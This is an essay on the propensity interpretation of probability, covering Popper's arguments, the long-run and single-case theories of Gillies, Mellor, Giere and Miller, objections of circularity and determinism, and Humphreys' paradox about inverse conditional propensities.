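# The propensity interpretation of probability and single-case forecasts

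## Popper's answer to the problem of the single event

According to the propensity interpretation, a probability is a propensity, meaning a physical tendency of a situation to produce a certain outcome, or to produce it with a certain frequency. The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed this interpretation in 1957. He wanted a theory that allowed even an event that happens only once to have an objective probability.

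Physicists give a particular radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. If someone tosses a new coin once and then melts it down, they would ordinarily say that it had a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. Yet the atom either decays in that period or survives it, and the coin shows one face, so nothing in either outcome corresponds to the 1/2. The problem of the single event is to explain what could make these probability statements true.

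### What the mathematics leaves open

The mathematics of probability takes such numbers as given. Under the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is negative, the set of all possible outcomes has probability 1, and if two outcomes exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is a ratio:

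P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

For a fair die, the probability of a one given that the number is odd is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Writing out the ratio in both directions yields Bayes' theorem:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

The theorem reverses a conditional probability. A doctor who knows how often sick patients test positive, how common the illness is and how common positive results are can work out the probability that a patient with a positive result is sick. That is an inverse probability, the probability of an earlier event or cause given a later event or effect. (Whether a physical tendency can have an inverse is the issue in Humphreys' paradox, a later objection to Popper's view.)

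Many quantities unrelated to chance satisfy the probability axioms. Alan Hájek observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) that lengths, areas and masses do so once they are scaled to total 1. An interpretation of probability therefore has to specify what the numbers measure.

Single-case probabilities might measure opinion. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and perhaps the sentence about the coin only reports the speaker's credence in heads. This is harder to accept for the radium atom, whose probability of decay does not seem to depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers call the objective probability of a particular event its chance, and propensity theories are one account of what chances are. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis connected chance and credence with a rule, the Principal Principle,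 under which someone who knows only that the chance of an event is x should have credence x in that event. The word "only" matters because a person who has already seen the coin land heads has no reason to keep a credence of 1/2. Lewis's rule relates chance to belief, but it does not by itself explain what feature of the atom or the coin the chance is.

### Frequencies and the lone event

In the 1930s Popper interpreted probability as frequency, as many working scientists have since. The simplest version of this view identifies the probability of heads with the proportion of heads among actual tosses. The group of similar cases from which one takes the proportion is the reference class. If a coin is tossed only once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, whether or not the coin is fair. This is the problem of the single case, and a few more tosses do not remove it. Two tosses allow only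 frequencies of 0, 1/2 and 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times counts as biased, because the tosses cannot split evenly between heads and tails.

Richard von Mises, the mathematician who gave the frequency view its most developed form, avoided these results by using infinite sequences, which he called collectives. In a collective, the relative frequency of each outcome tends towards a limit, and that limit is the outcome's probability. The limit is the same in any subsequence that a gambler could pick out by a rule without knowing outcomes in advance. Nobody has ever tossed a coin infinitely often, so for real coins the limit has to be hypothetical, the one the relative frequency would approach if the tossing went on for ever.

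Von Mises openly accepted that "probability of death" has no meaning when said of a single person, because a person belongs to many reference classes at once and the frequencies differ between them. In Hájek's example, the same person's probability of living to 80 may take one value among men, another among non-smokers and another among philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. Miller (2007), in *Tres pasos de las frecuencias a las propensiones*, illustrates the point with the probability that a given person will die on 15 March next year, which may be higher among mountaineers than among alchemists. The conclusion is harsher than von Mises made it sound, because collectives are infinite and so, by the same standard, the phrase has no meaning for a million people either.

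Popper's early position, which he later set out to replace, was a compromise. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934), he allowed a single event a "formally singular" probability based on the sequence to which it belongs. On this view, the third throw of a die after nine o'clock this morning has probability 1/6 of showing a six because it belongs to a long sequence in which a sixth of the throws show a six.

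### From the sequence to the conditions

Del Santo (2018), in *The physical motivations for a propensity interpretation of probability*, says Popper began moving from the frequency theory to propensities in 1950. Popper lectured on propensities in 1953, presented them at a symposium in Bristol in 1957, and published a fuller paper in 1959. In that paper he gave two reasons for the change, the interpretation of quantum theory and flaws he had found in his own treatment of single events. The philosopher William Kneale suggested that muddles in the frequency theory had driven Popper away from it, but Popper did not think the theory was inconsistent and replied that he and several mathematicians had cleared up those muddles long before.

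The double-slit experiment gave Popper a reason from quantum physics to adopt the propensity interpretation. Particles pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits and strike a screen behind it. Opening the second slit changes the pattern of hits and makes them rarer in some places. Popper held that each particle goes through only one slit, and that the other slit does not act on the particle but changes the propensities, because these belong to the whole experimental arrangement. He called this something like a crucial experiment against the purely statistical interpretation.

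That claim is hard to defend. Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, could not see how the experiment decides between the two views. A frequency theorist can easily reply that one slit open and two slits open are different experiments, with different sequences and frequencies. According to Del Santo, physicists ignored the idea for at least a decade.

Popper's argument from dice is much better. Its fullest version is in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper 1983), which was in proof by 1957. Popper imagines a loaded die that long experience has shown to land six in very nearly 1/4 of throws. He then inserts two or three throws of a fair die into a long sequence of throws of the loaded one. The frequency of sixes in the sequence remains 1/4, since so few throws cannot shift it. If an event's probability is just the frequency in its sequence, each inserted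 throw has a 1/4 probability of landing six, but everyone will say that the probability is 1/6.

The frequency theorist can't treat the three throws as a sequence of their own, because the frequency of sixes in three throws can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, never 1/6. The theorist has to say instead that the inserted throws get their probability from a long, imagined run of throws with the fair die. Popper admitted that he would once have given this reply himself. But the inserted throws belong both to the actual sequence, where the frequency is 1/4, and to the imagined one, where it is 1/6, and the reply doesn't explain why the imagined one should determine their probability.

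The only available answer is that these throws were made with a fair die. The frequency theorist must therefore add the restriction that a sequence can define a probability only if the same generating conditions are repeated throughout it. These conditions are the whole arrangement that produces the outcome, here the die and the way it is thrown. Popper thought most frequency theorists had taken this restriction for granted. Though it looks harmless, it makes the probability depend on the conditions, and the sequence is only what they would yield if someone repeated them. Popper therefore concluded that "a singular event may have a probability even though it may occur only once". The melted coin had its probability of 1/2 because of how someone tossed it, so it does not matter that there were no further tosses.

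Popper used a variation on the case to argue that the difference between 1/4 and 1/6 does not lie in what the observer knows. In this version, the bettors know that the sequence contains three fair throws but not which they are. A sensible betting rate on every throw is then close to 1/4, including the three fair ones. Yet the bettors would still say that the probability of a six on each of those three throws, whichever they are, is 1/6. By "probability" here, they cannot mean the rate at which it is reasonable to bet given what they know. Popper thought this a minor point, but it clearly distinguishes chance from credence.

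The main argument is convincing against the idea that mere membership of a sequence fixes an event's probability, but it does less to show that the conditions contain a tendency. Popper held that anyone who makes probability depend on the conditions must picture them as disposed to produce certain frequencies, and has "inadvertently" become a propensity theorist. A stubborn frequency theorist could accept the restriction to repeated conditions without accepting that the conditions have any such disposition.

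The argument also works best where it is clear which conditions to repeat. Miller, a close associate of Popper's, gives the example of a half-silvered glass that transmits some photons and reflects the rest. The frequencies are stable, and no known procedure for selecting photons changes them. The death of a particular person is different, because every further fact about diet or occupation may define a new set of conditions with a new frequency. Popper himself held that people can only conjecture which features of a situation its propensities depend on.

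### Peirce's die, and the charge of a new word

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had said something similar in 1910. He wrote that to say a die has probability 1/3 of showing a multiple of three is to say that it has a certain "would-be", a property rather like a man's habit, which could express itself fully only in an endless series of throws. Peirce placed this property in the die, but Popper placed propensities in the whole situation. In Popper's example, a penny tossed on to a tennis court lands heads about half the time, but the same penny lands heads less often on soft sand or mud, where it can come to rest on its edge. Propensities are in this respect like Newtonian forces, which relate at least two bodies and do not belong to any one of them alone.

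At the Bristol symposium, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite missed or dismissed the difference between the propensity and frequency interpretations. He commented that Popper was stating the frequency theory in the same admirable way as Peirce, using the word "propensity" to bring out the likeness to a habit. Popper had invited this reading in his 1957 paper, where he called the new view a reformed statistical interpretation and said that it differed from the frequency view only in ascribing probability to the experimental arrangement instead of the sequence. Miller considers that description very incomplete, chiefly because Popper later made the single case primary and kept frequencies only as a means of testing.

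Critics have long suspected that the early view adds little to frequentism. Suppes asked in 1974 whether the two differed formally at all. In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) doubts that Popper's version contributes much and defends a repaired form of von Mises's theory. On this repaired version, an event has a probability only if it can recur in similar conditions and its frequency stabilises. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise says that propensity accounts have a "frequentist flavour", and calls the propensity itself a "mysterious property".

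Vervoort's definition requires similar conditions, so it already includes the restriction that the loaded die was meant to make frequency theorists accept. This supports Popper's case for the restriction, but it also supports his critics' claim that little separates the two views once the restriction is accepted. Popper's view clearly differs from a theory of actual frequencies, because it gives the melted coin a probability of 1/2 where the actual frequency is 0 or 1. It differs little from a theory of hypothetical frequencies. Both now say that the coin would have landed heads about half the time if the tossing had continued, and Popper adds that something about the tossing makes this so.

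Popper anticipated a frequency theorist's objection that "propensity" is just a new word that suggests urges, and replied that people could once have said the same of "force". Physicists posit unseen forces to explain measurable accelerations, and in the same way a propensity explains observable frequencies. The analogy is a fair defence of unobservable properties in general. Whether it suits propensities depends on how they are supposed to produce the frequencies, and explaining that was the view's most serious early difficulty.

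### The charge of circularity

People identify a disposition by what it does. Sugar, for example, is soluble because it would dissolve in water. On Popper's first account, a fair die would display its propensity of 1/6 to land six by landing six about a sixth of the time over a long run of throws. Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, points out that this is false as it stands. The throws are independent, so a fair die can land six every time. The probability of n sixes in a row is (1/6)^n, or about one in 60 million for ten throws, and every other particular sequence of ten results is equally improbable. Evenly mixed sequences turn up in practice because there are vastly more of them.

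What the die will do, then, is produce roughly the right frequency with high probability. In 60 throws the number of sixes falls between 9 and 11, within a tenth of the expected 10, with a probability of only about 0.4. In 6,000 throws it falls between 900 and 1,100 with a probability above 0.999. The general result is the weak law of large numbers. If m is the number of sixes in n independent throws and p is the probability of a six on each, then for any margin ε above zero, however small,

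P( |m/n − p| < ε ) → 1 as n grows.

Popper's explanation of probability is circular. He explains probability as propensity, and propensity as a disposition to produce certain frequencies, but the disposition produces those frequencies only with high probability. The circularity remains even for an infinite run of throws of a die, because the right frequency then has probability 1 but a run of nothing but sixes is still possible.

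Popper also described propensities in other ways, and Rosenthal finds the same circularity in each. If a propensity's display is the outcome of a single throw of a die, that outcome occurs only with probability 1/6, so the account is still circular, though in fewer steps. If a propensity is a cause of a certain strength, a stronger cause is only more likely to produce its effect. If it is the "weight" of a possibility, a weightier possibility is just a more probable one.

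One possible answer draws on Popper's argument that people read probabilities very close to 0 or 1 as predictions, "almost never" and "almost always", and that the law of large numbers turns a probability of 1/2 into such a prediction about a long series. A scientist who follows this policy can test whether a die is fair, and would reject that claim if 6,000 throws yielded 1,500 sixes. This is a sensible rule for testing, and statisticians do much the same. But the rule governs when to give up a hypothesis about a propensity, and it doesn't explain what "very improbable" means to someone who doesn't already understand it.

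The better reply is to refuse the demand for a definition. Propensity is then a basic theoretical term, like force or charge, and no theory can define all its terms without circularity. Rosenthal himself allows that the view can survive in this form, which also fits Popper's account of his project. Popper said he was proposing a physical, or perhaps metaphysical, hypothesis that every experimental arrangement generates propensities, and denied that he was analysing the meaning of the word "probability". In 1959 he wrote that frequencies can test these propensities, but in his 1983 book he wrote that they "sometimes" can, which matters a good deal for events nobody can repeat. Read as a hypothesis, the theory can use the law of large numbers without difficulty. Miller does so, taking the law to state that there is a propensity close to 1 for a long series to show a frequency close to p.

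The circularity is then logically harmless, but the account still lacks what a definition would have provided. Suppes raised this problem about the axioms of probability. He could state theorems showing that Kolmogorov's rules hold for the classical definition of probability, which counts equally possible cases, for limiting frequencies, and for numbers derived from suitably ordered personal judgements. He found no such theorem for propensities, nor any independent laws from which to derive one. Newtonian forces, by contrast, have their own laws, which specify how forces add and that two particles exert equal and opposite forces on each other. A propensity theorist can stipulate that propensities obey the axioms, but this doesn't show that anything fits the stipulation, a point Hájek makes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy using the example of defining a witch.

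The link between propensities and frequencies also remains unexplained. In Newton's theory, a given total force on a given mass produces a definite acceleration. Any law that leads from a propensity to a frequency, however, gives that frequency only with some probability, which on this view is another propensity. Such a law also requires the throws to be independent and the conditions constant, which is a further assumption about the world. Rosenthal argues that propensities remain obscure because nothing links them to anything observable.

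The Principal Principle, which ties rational belief to known chances, poses another difficulty. If a propensity is simply a basic feature of the physical world, it is unclear why learning that a die's propensity to land six is 1/6 should oblige anyone to believe to degree 1/6 that it will. Lewis instead characterises chance as whatever constrains rational belief in this way. Rosenthal thinks this leaves it obscure how anything in nature could do so.

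## Long-run and single-case propensities: Gillies, Mellor and others

Popper described propensities sometimes as tendencies to produce frequencies and sometimes as tendencies to produce a particular result. Later philosophers mostly chose one or the other, and Gillies (2000) classified their theories accordingly in *Varieties of propensity*. A long-run propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce, over many repetitions, a frequency close to the probability. A single-case propensity is a tendency of a situation to produce a particular result on a single occasion.

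Long-run and single-case propensities differ even when they have the same numerical value. Suppose a fair die has a probability of 1/6 of landing three. On a long-run theory, the throwing arrangement has an extremely strong tendency to yield threes about a sixth of the time, and 1/6 is the frequency it tends to produce, not the strength of the tendency. On a single-case theory, the arrangement has a weak tendency to yield a three on this throw, and 1/6 is the strength of that tendency.

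The choice hardly affects what anyone would bet on dice, but it matters more for the probability of a death. Suppose a man of 60 smokes and cycles to work, and we want to know how probable it is that he will die within a year. At made-up rates, 1% of men aged 60 die within the year, as do 2% of those who smoke and 0.5% of those who cycle to work. Nobody has counted the deaths among those who do both. The man also has a narrowed artery that no doctor has found.

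### Gillies and repeatable conditions

On Gillies's theory, all three rates can reflect objective probabilities, because being a man of 60, being one who smokes and being one who cycles are all repeatable conditions. The man himself has no further objective probability of dying. An insurer still needs some credence that he will die, and should base it on the frequencies. But a second insurer who weighs the smoking and the cycling differently and reaches another number need not be wrong about any physical fact.

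This gives up the objective single-case probability Popper wanted, with good reason. Several sets of generating conditions apply to the man at once, so Popper's move from sequences to conditions doesn't determine a single probability in the man's case.

Von Mises also denied that one person has a probability of death, but he defined probability as a limiting frequency. Gillies rejects that sort of definition and connects probability with frequency through testing, as he first proposed at length in *An Objective Theory of Probability* (1973). His "falsifying rule" says that investigators should treat a hypothesis about a probability as refuted if the observed result falls in a range that the hypothesis makes very improbable. The rule resembles Popper's policy of reading "very improbable" as "almost never". For example, if 60-year-old smokers have a death rate of 2% and their deaths are independent,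 the probability of between 173 and 227 deaths in a group of 10,000 is about 0.95. With a cut-off of 5%, a count outside that range refutes the hypothesis.

According to *Gillies' Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 7* (2014), a blogger's summary of part of Gillies's later book, the rule and the probability axioms together yield the two empirical laws on which von Mises built his theory. The first is that frequencies settle down as trials accumulate. The rule turns this from a very probable result into a prediction. The second is that no gambling system works. A gambler who picks throws without knowing their outcomes has only picked another series of independent throws with the same probability, so the same prediction applies to it.

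The rule has drawbacks, since its 5% significance level is a convention and a true hypothesis will fail about one such test in twenty. Like Popper's policy, the rule can't define probability, but Gillies does not offer it as a definition.

Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, regards this as the most accomplished theory of its kind but rejects its identification of propensities with objective probabilities. The paper's main argument is a variant of Humphreys' paradox, which concerns inverse probabilities. A simpler worry is that if the die's tendency to produce the right frequency is extremely strong and the probability of a three is only 1/6, the two can hardly be the same quantity. Suárez would treat propensities as properties that explain the probabilities of chancy objects.

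### Mellor: a disposition that displays itself in chances

D. H. Mellor had distinguished propensity from chance long before, in *The Matter of Chance* (1971). He begins with the ordinary dispositions of lasting things. A fragile glass would break if dropped on a hard floor. The drop is the trial and the breaking is the display, and a glass that survives a suitable drop was not fragile at the time. A coin's bias can't work quite this way, because the same coin, tossed in the same way, can land heads once and tails another time. So Mellor takes the display of the bias to be the whole chance distribution, meaning the chances of heads, tails and edge, which stays the same from toss to toss.

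Mellor applies this to radioactive decay and to the rise in people's risk of death with age. A radium atom with a half-life of 1,600 years has a constant decay rate of (ln 2)/1,600, or about 0.0004 a year, however long it has lasted. The human counterpart, which actuaries call the force of mortality, is the momentary death rate among people who have reached a given age. It rises through most of adult life. On this account the man of 60 has a disposition of his own. The trial is living through the year, and the display is a pair of chances, perhaps 1.4% for death and 98.6% for survival. The death rates among smokers and cyclists are evidence about his disposition, and he has only one, however many classes he belongs to.

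Chance, for Mellor, is the degree of belief that knowledge of the propensity would warrant. Anyone who knew the man's disposition would be right to believe to degree 0.014 that he will die this year. To show why one particular degree is right, Mellor imagines a gambler who must bet repeatedly on the same kind of event and aims only to avoid a loss. If she pays q each time for a ticket worth 1 when the event occurs, and it occurs m times in n trials, her average gain is

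m/n − q.

If the chance of the event is p, m/n will very probably end up close to p, so she can expect to break even only if she sets q equal to p.

Glynn (2011), in *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance*, replies that whether the gambler breaks even depends on how often the event happens, and the propensity seems to add nothing. Glynn also doubts the comparison with the glass, because a fragile glass gives rise to a chance distribution too, with nearly all the chance on breaking. The coin's bias should then be compared with the glass's relation to that distribution, so examples of fragility explaining a breakage do not show that a bias explains a chance.

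Mellor's argument has another weakness here, because it justifies a betting rate over many trials and the man is 60 for only one year.

### Giere, Fetzer, Miller and the later Popper

In *Objective Single-Case Probabilities and the Foundations of Statistics* (1973), the American philosopher of science Ronald Giere treated a single-case propensity as a theoretical quantity, like electric charge, and did not define it in terms of belief or frequency. Physicists do not define charge as the reading on an electrometer, and in the same way a death rate is only evidence about a man's propensity to die. In *Propensity representations of probability*, Suppes agreed that propensity theorists should treat the single case as fundamental, because the single case was one of the real reasons for leaving the frequency theory.

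Starting from the single case has a mathematical advantage. If n people have independent propensities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to die within the year, the expected death rate among them is the average,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n,

and in a large group the actual rate will very probably be close to it. The people need not be alike. A long-run propensity does not allow the reverse step, because a group's death rate leaves open how the risk divides among its members. This is the best argument for Giere's order of explanation, although the step from propensities to frequencies still passes through "very probably", which invites the charge of circularity that Popper faced.

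Giere's comparison with charge doesn't settle which facts about the man determine the number. In *Statistical probabilities*, Fetzer (1974) treated single-case propensities and long-run frequencies as rival accounts of what "probability" means in statistical laws. Fetzer later argued that a propensity depends on the complete set of causally relevant conditions. That set includes the man's smoking, his narrowed artery and the traffic on his route. It presumably excludes the colour of his bicycle, even if owners of red bicycles happen to have died more often. Fetzer's condition therefore gives a physical criterion for choosing among the man's many reference classes. Another man could in principle satisfy the same conditions and would then have the same propensity.

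Popper's late book *A World of Propensities* (1990) goes further and makes propensities "properties of the whole physical situation". In *Critical Rationalism* (1994), Miller likewise attributes them to the complete state of the world at the time, or at least to everything near enough to affect the outcome. One argument for this is that a person's prospects can change while his body stays the same. If the local hospital acquires a better treatment for heart attacks, the man becomes more likely to survive the year. Mellor could answer that the hospital is part of the trial, as the hard floor is for the glass, but then the disposition yields a number only once someone has specified the trial in detail. Miller and the later Popper need no such specification and no choice of reference class. On their view, the man has one propensity to die this year because he is in one situation, which will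 never recur exactly.

### Can anyone test a single-case propensity?

Gillies objects that claims about single-case propensities are untestable and therefore "metaphysical rather than scientific". Whether the man survives the year or dies, the outcome is consistent with both a propensity of 1.4% and one of 14%. A test needs repetitions, and on the view of Miller and the later Popper there are none.

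Repetitions under Fetzer's conditions are possible, but their outcomes provide limited evidence about individual propensities. If 10,000 men each have a 1% propensity to die this year, the expected number of deaths is 100, with a standard deviation of 9.95. If half the men instead have a propensity of 0.2% and the other half 1.8%, the expected number is still 100, and the standard deviation is 9.92. No realistic count of deaths could distinguish the two cases, even though nobody in the second has a propensity of 1%.

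A defender of single-case propensities can answer that doctors might find out what separates the two halves. If it is a narrowed artery, they would see about 10 deaths in one half and 90 in the other, and could reject the claim that the original conditions included everything relevant. So a claim that a list of conditions is complete can fail a test, which is all that Popper himself required of a hypothesis. But it can pass every test so far and still be false, because a further factor may split each half again.

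Evidence from other cases can also support a single-case value if that value follows from a law. Physicists can assign a decay rate to a particular radium atom without repeated trials on it, because they have tested the law on vast numbers of other atoms. Mellor similarly supposes that experimenters might learn how a coin's chance of heads varies with its centre of gravity. They could then predict the chance for a new coin, even if it were melted down after one toss.

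If the law itself has passed many tests, this is a good answer to Gillies for atoms and coins, but a weak one for the man, since no known law gives a risk of death from a complete description of a person and his surroundings.

The objection also applies in part to long-run theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics might also call long-run propensities metaphysical, since they are supposed to be something over and above observed frequencies. Long-run theories also assume that an arrangement behaves stably. Death rates among men of 60 have changed considerably over the past century, so even "repeatable conditions" repeat only roughly. Still, Gillies can say what observation would count against a death rate of 2% among smokers, while Miller can't do the same for a propensity of 1.4% for this man.

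### Does "propensity" name anything?

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that propensities are empty in the same way as the "dormitive virtue" in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*. In the play, a candidate doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, that is, a power to put people to sleep. Christopher Hitchcock grants that something about a coin and its tossing gives heads a certain frequency, but complains that calling this a propensity "does little to indicate just what this property is".

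Hitchcock's criticism of the comparison with charge is more damaging. Physicists discovered by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would reveal whether propensities are ever negative, or whether the propensities of exclusive outcomes add up. Suppes had already noticed this gap between propensities and the probability axioms. Antony Eagle uses it as an objection in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (2004), and it is probably the strongest of his twenty-one arguments.

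Mellor has the best reply to the charge of relabelling. "Dormitive virtue" is a poor explanation only while sleep is the sole evidence for it. Fragility explains why a glass broke, because laws connect it to the glass's molecular structure, which people can examine without breaking anything. Likewise, a coin's bias depends on its centre of gravity, and the man's risk depends on his arteries and lungs. Mellor generalises this into a principle of "connectivity", that two physical systems can never differ in just one property, so a difference in propensity requires some other difference.

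This principle implies that heads and tails each have a chance of 1/2 if a coin can land only heads or tails and its two sides are alike in everything that affects its bias. Suppose someone chalks a T on the heads side and an H on the tails side. The chalk doesn't affect the bias, so the side marked H now has every relevant property that the heads side had before. By connectivity, the chance of landing with the H up equals the original chance of heads. But the side marked H is the tails side, so heads and tails have equal chances, and each must be 1/2. The argument derives this number from the coin's physical symmetry, without the older assumption that people should treat outcomes as equally probable when they know no reason to favour one.

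Glynn points out that the derivation doesn't require propensities. It works for anyone who accepts that chances can't differ unless something else about the coin differs, and a sophisticated frequentist can accept that. Glynn seems right. Connectivity shows that a claim about the man's propensity can have content, because the claim implies that someone with the same arteries, habits and surroundings would run the same risk, but this doesn't show that a propensity exists in addition to the arteries, the habits and the chance of death.

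### If the world is deterministic

Under determinism, the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The man's propensity to die within the year is therefore 1 if they fix that he will die in March, and 0 if they fix that he will survive the year. A death rate of 1% among men of 60 then means that one man in a hundred has a propensity of 1 and the rest have a propensity of 0, not that each man has a weak tendency to die.

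If determinism is true, Miller's and the later Popper's theories allow no propensities between 0 and 1, because they include the whole situation, which determines the outcome. Fetzer's theory has the same result if the causally relevant conditions are enough to determine the outcome. David Lewis also held that determinism rules out chances between 0 and 1. Determinism doesn't threaten Gillies's theory, because conditions such as "a man of 60 who smokes" leave out most of what decides whether such a man dies, and they can produce a stable death rate whether or not determinism is true.

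Popper answered that the world is not deterministic. Standard quantum mechanics supports this for the radium atom, but it does not show that a man's propensity to die this year is close to 1.4%. Chance events among atoms might make almost no difference to his heart, so his propensity could be 0.0001% or 99.9999%. Indeterminism allows large objects to have intermediate propensities, but we cannot infer from it how far those propensities are from 0 or 1.

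*Are objective chances compatible with determinism? (2017)* lists coin flips, dice rolls and the weather as things that appear to be matters of chance. Coin flips show why people hesitate to give up such chances even if physics determines each toss. A coin thrown upwards at 2.4 metres a second and caught at the same height stays in the air for about half a second. At 38 turns a second, it completes between 18 and 19 turns. Increasing its speed or spin by less than 3% adds half a turn and reverses the result. The mathematician Joseph Keller showed in 1986 that for fast enough tosses, almost any smooth spread of speeds and spins gives heads about half the time. That is an objective fact about coins and the people who toss them, but it concerns a spread of tosses. A toss with one exact speed and spin still has only one possible result. Classical mechanics thus supports a long-run propensity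 of 1/2 but no single-case propensity other than 0 or 1.

Suppes, in *Some further remarks on propensity*, noted that classical mechanics allows very different kinds of talk about propensities, and doubted that any unified theory of them could be deep. Mellor's position is less clear, because his own summary of *The Matter of Chance* says that propensities entail indeterminism, while Glynn reports that the book allows things to display propensities even when the laws for their smallest parts are deterministic. Both can be true only if determinism, in Mellor's sense, requires more than deterministic laws at the smallest scale.

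Another way to keep intermediate chances is to stop treating them as propensities. On Lewis's "best-system" account, the laws of nature are the theorems of the true theory that best combines simplicity with informativeness, and if the theory includes probabilities, it must also fit what actually happens. Barry Loewer argues that such a theory can contain both deterministic laws and a probability distribution over the world's initial conditions. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motions of particles, already combines the two. Loewer agrees with Lewis that propensities, understood as the degree to which one state tends to cause another, can't lie between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. Best-system chances can, so the man might have a 1.4% chance of dying this year even if the world is deterministic. That number would come from the pattern of events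 across the whole history of the universe, not from any tendency in his situation.

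## Humphreys' paradox: do propensities obey the laws of probability?

Suppes complained that nobody had shown that propensities obey the probability axioms. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that they cannot, because propensities have a causal direction that conditional probabilities lack. A cause tends to produce its effect, but an effect does not tend to produce its cause. Yet if A and B have probabilities above zero and P(A | B) has a value, Bayes' theorem also gives a value for P(B | A).

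*On the relation between quantum theory and probability* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with two dice, a fair one and a rigged one that lands three with probability 1/4. Someone picks one of them at random, throws it and gets a three. The probability that they picked the rigged die is

(1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2) = 3/5.

The rigged die has a propensity of 1/4 to land three, but it would be very artificial to say that the three has a propensity of 3/5 to have come from the rigged die. Milne (1986), in *Can There Be a Realist Single-Case Interpretation of Probability?*, quotes another example from Wesley Salmon, who reported Humphreys's criticism in 1979. Suitable statistics might give a probability of 3/4 that a certain person died from a shot through the head, but it would be strange to conclude that the corpse has a propensity of 3/4 to have had its skull perforated by a bullet.

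These examples show at most that some probabilities are not propensities. Suárez distinguishes this from the converse claim, that some propensities are not probabilities. A propensity theorist could accept the first claim and say that the theory covers the 1/4 but not the 3/5. The second would be much more damaging to the theory, since Popper and most of his successors took propensities to obey the probability calculus. Humphreys's formal proof, published in 1985 as *Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities*, is an argument for the second claim.

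### The photon and the mirror

A source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror. Let I be the event that the photon reaches the mirror, and T the later event that it passes through. Neither is certain in advance. All the propensities in the proof belong to the situation at one time, before either event, and Pr stands for a propensity at that time. Humphreys assumes three values:

Pr(I) = q, where q is more than 0 and less than 1;

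Pr(T | I) = p, where p is more than 0;

Pr(T | not I) = 0, because a photon cannot pass through a mirror it never reaches.

He adds an assumption of independence:

Pr(I | T) = Pr(I | not T) = Pr(I) = q.

The thought behind it is that whatever the photon does at the mirror comes too late to alter its propensity to get there.

The contradiction takes three steps. By the multiplication rule, the propensity for both events is

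Pr(I and T) = Pr(T | I) × Pr(I) = pq.

The photon can pass through only by way of the mirror, so the total propensity for T is

Pr(T) = Pr(T | I) × Pr(I) + Pr(T | not I) × Pr(not I) = pq + 0 = pq.

Applying the multiplication rule in the other order, with the independence assumption, gives

Pr(I and T) = Pr(I | T) × Pr(T) = q × pq = pq².

So pq = pq². Since p and q are both above zero, q must be 1, which contradicts the first assumption, that q is less than 1.

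If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the propensity for the photon to reach the mirror and pass through works out to both 0.40 and 0.32. The inverse propensity, Pr(I | T), is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1 by Bayes' theorem but 0.8 by the independence assumption.

Del Santo and Gisin give a shorter version of Humphreys' argument in *Potentiality realism* (2023). If a later effect makes no difference to the propensity of its cause, Bayes' theorem implies that the cause makes no difference to the propensity of the effect. In the photon's case, Pr(T | I) would then have to equal Pr(T), but the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.4. Del Santo and Gisin agree with the physicist Leslie Ballentine that Humphreys proved a theorem and did not discover a paradox. The assumptions can't all be true, but the proof doesn't show which to give up.

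Independence looks the most doubtful, at least if we think about frequencies. Of 1,000 photons, about 800 would reach the mirror and 400 would pass through. All 400 that passed through reached the mirror, as did 400 of the 600 that did not pass through. The frequencies of reaching the mirror in the two groups are therefore 1 and 2/3, whereas under the assumption both would be 0.8. Humphreys must mean that the source is just as strongly disposed to send the photon to the mirror whatever the photon does afterwards, which is not a claim about frequencies.

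### Denying independence

McCurdy rejected the independence assumption in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996). The apparatus can't produce a photon that passes through the mirror without reaching it, so Pr(I | T) is 1. McCurdy got this value from the physical arrangement, without using Bayes' theorem.

Miller had already proposed a reading of conditional propensities that gives the same result. On this reading, Pr(A | C) is the present world's propensity to develop into one where A happens, given that it develops into one where C happens. Both events are possible outcomes of the present situation, and their order doesn't matter.

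Miller's reading also addresses a separate objection from Milne. The probability that a fair die lands six, given that it lands on an even number, is 1/3. But once the die has landed on an even number, it has already landed two, four or six, so whether it lands six is no longer a matter of chance. Milne concluded that a single-case conditional probability between 0 and 1 makes sense only if the condition comes before the outcome. If two coins are tossed one after the other, his view allows such a probability for heads on the second given heads on the first, but not the reverse. Miller replies that we suppose before the throw that the die will land on an even number, when whether it will land six is still a matter of chance.

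Humphreys (2004), in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, accepts this as a powerful answer to objections like Milne's, but denies that it answers his own. The first of his two replies is a new example directed at McCurdy, who had said that reaching the mirror and passing through it share causal factors in the apparatus. Humphreys imagines a radioactive source inside a spherical detector that is shielded from all other radiation but misses some particles. Radioactive decay is irreducibly chancy, so no earlier factor could both bring about an emission and show up in its later detection. Humphreys concludes that detection does not change the propensity for emission, which remains below 1.

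This counts against McCurdy's appeal to shared causal factors, but not against Miller's reading. Every course of events in which the detector registers a particle from the source includes the emission of that particle, so the conditional propensity on Miller's reading is 1 without any hidden factor. Humphreys nevertheless lists independence as true on this reading, which seems to be a mistake.

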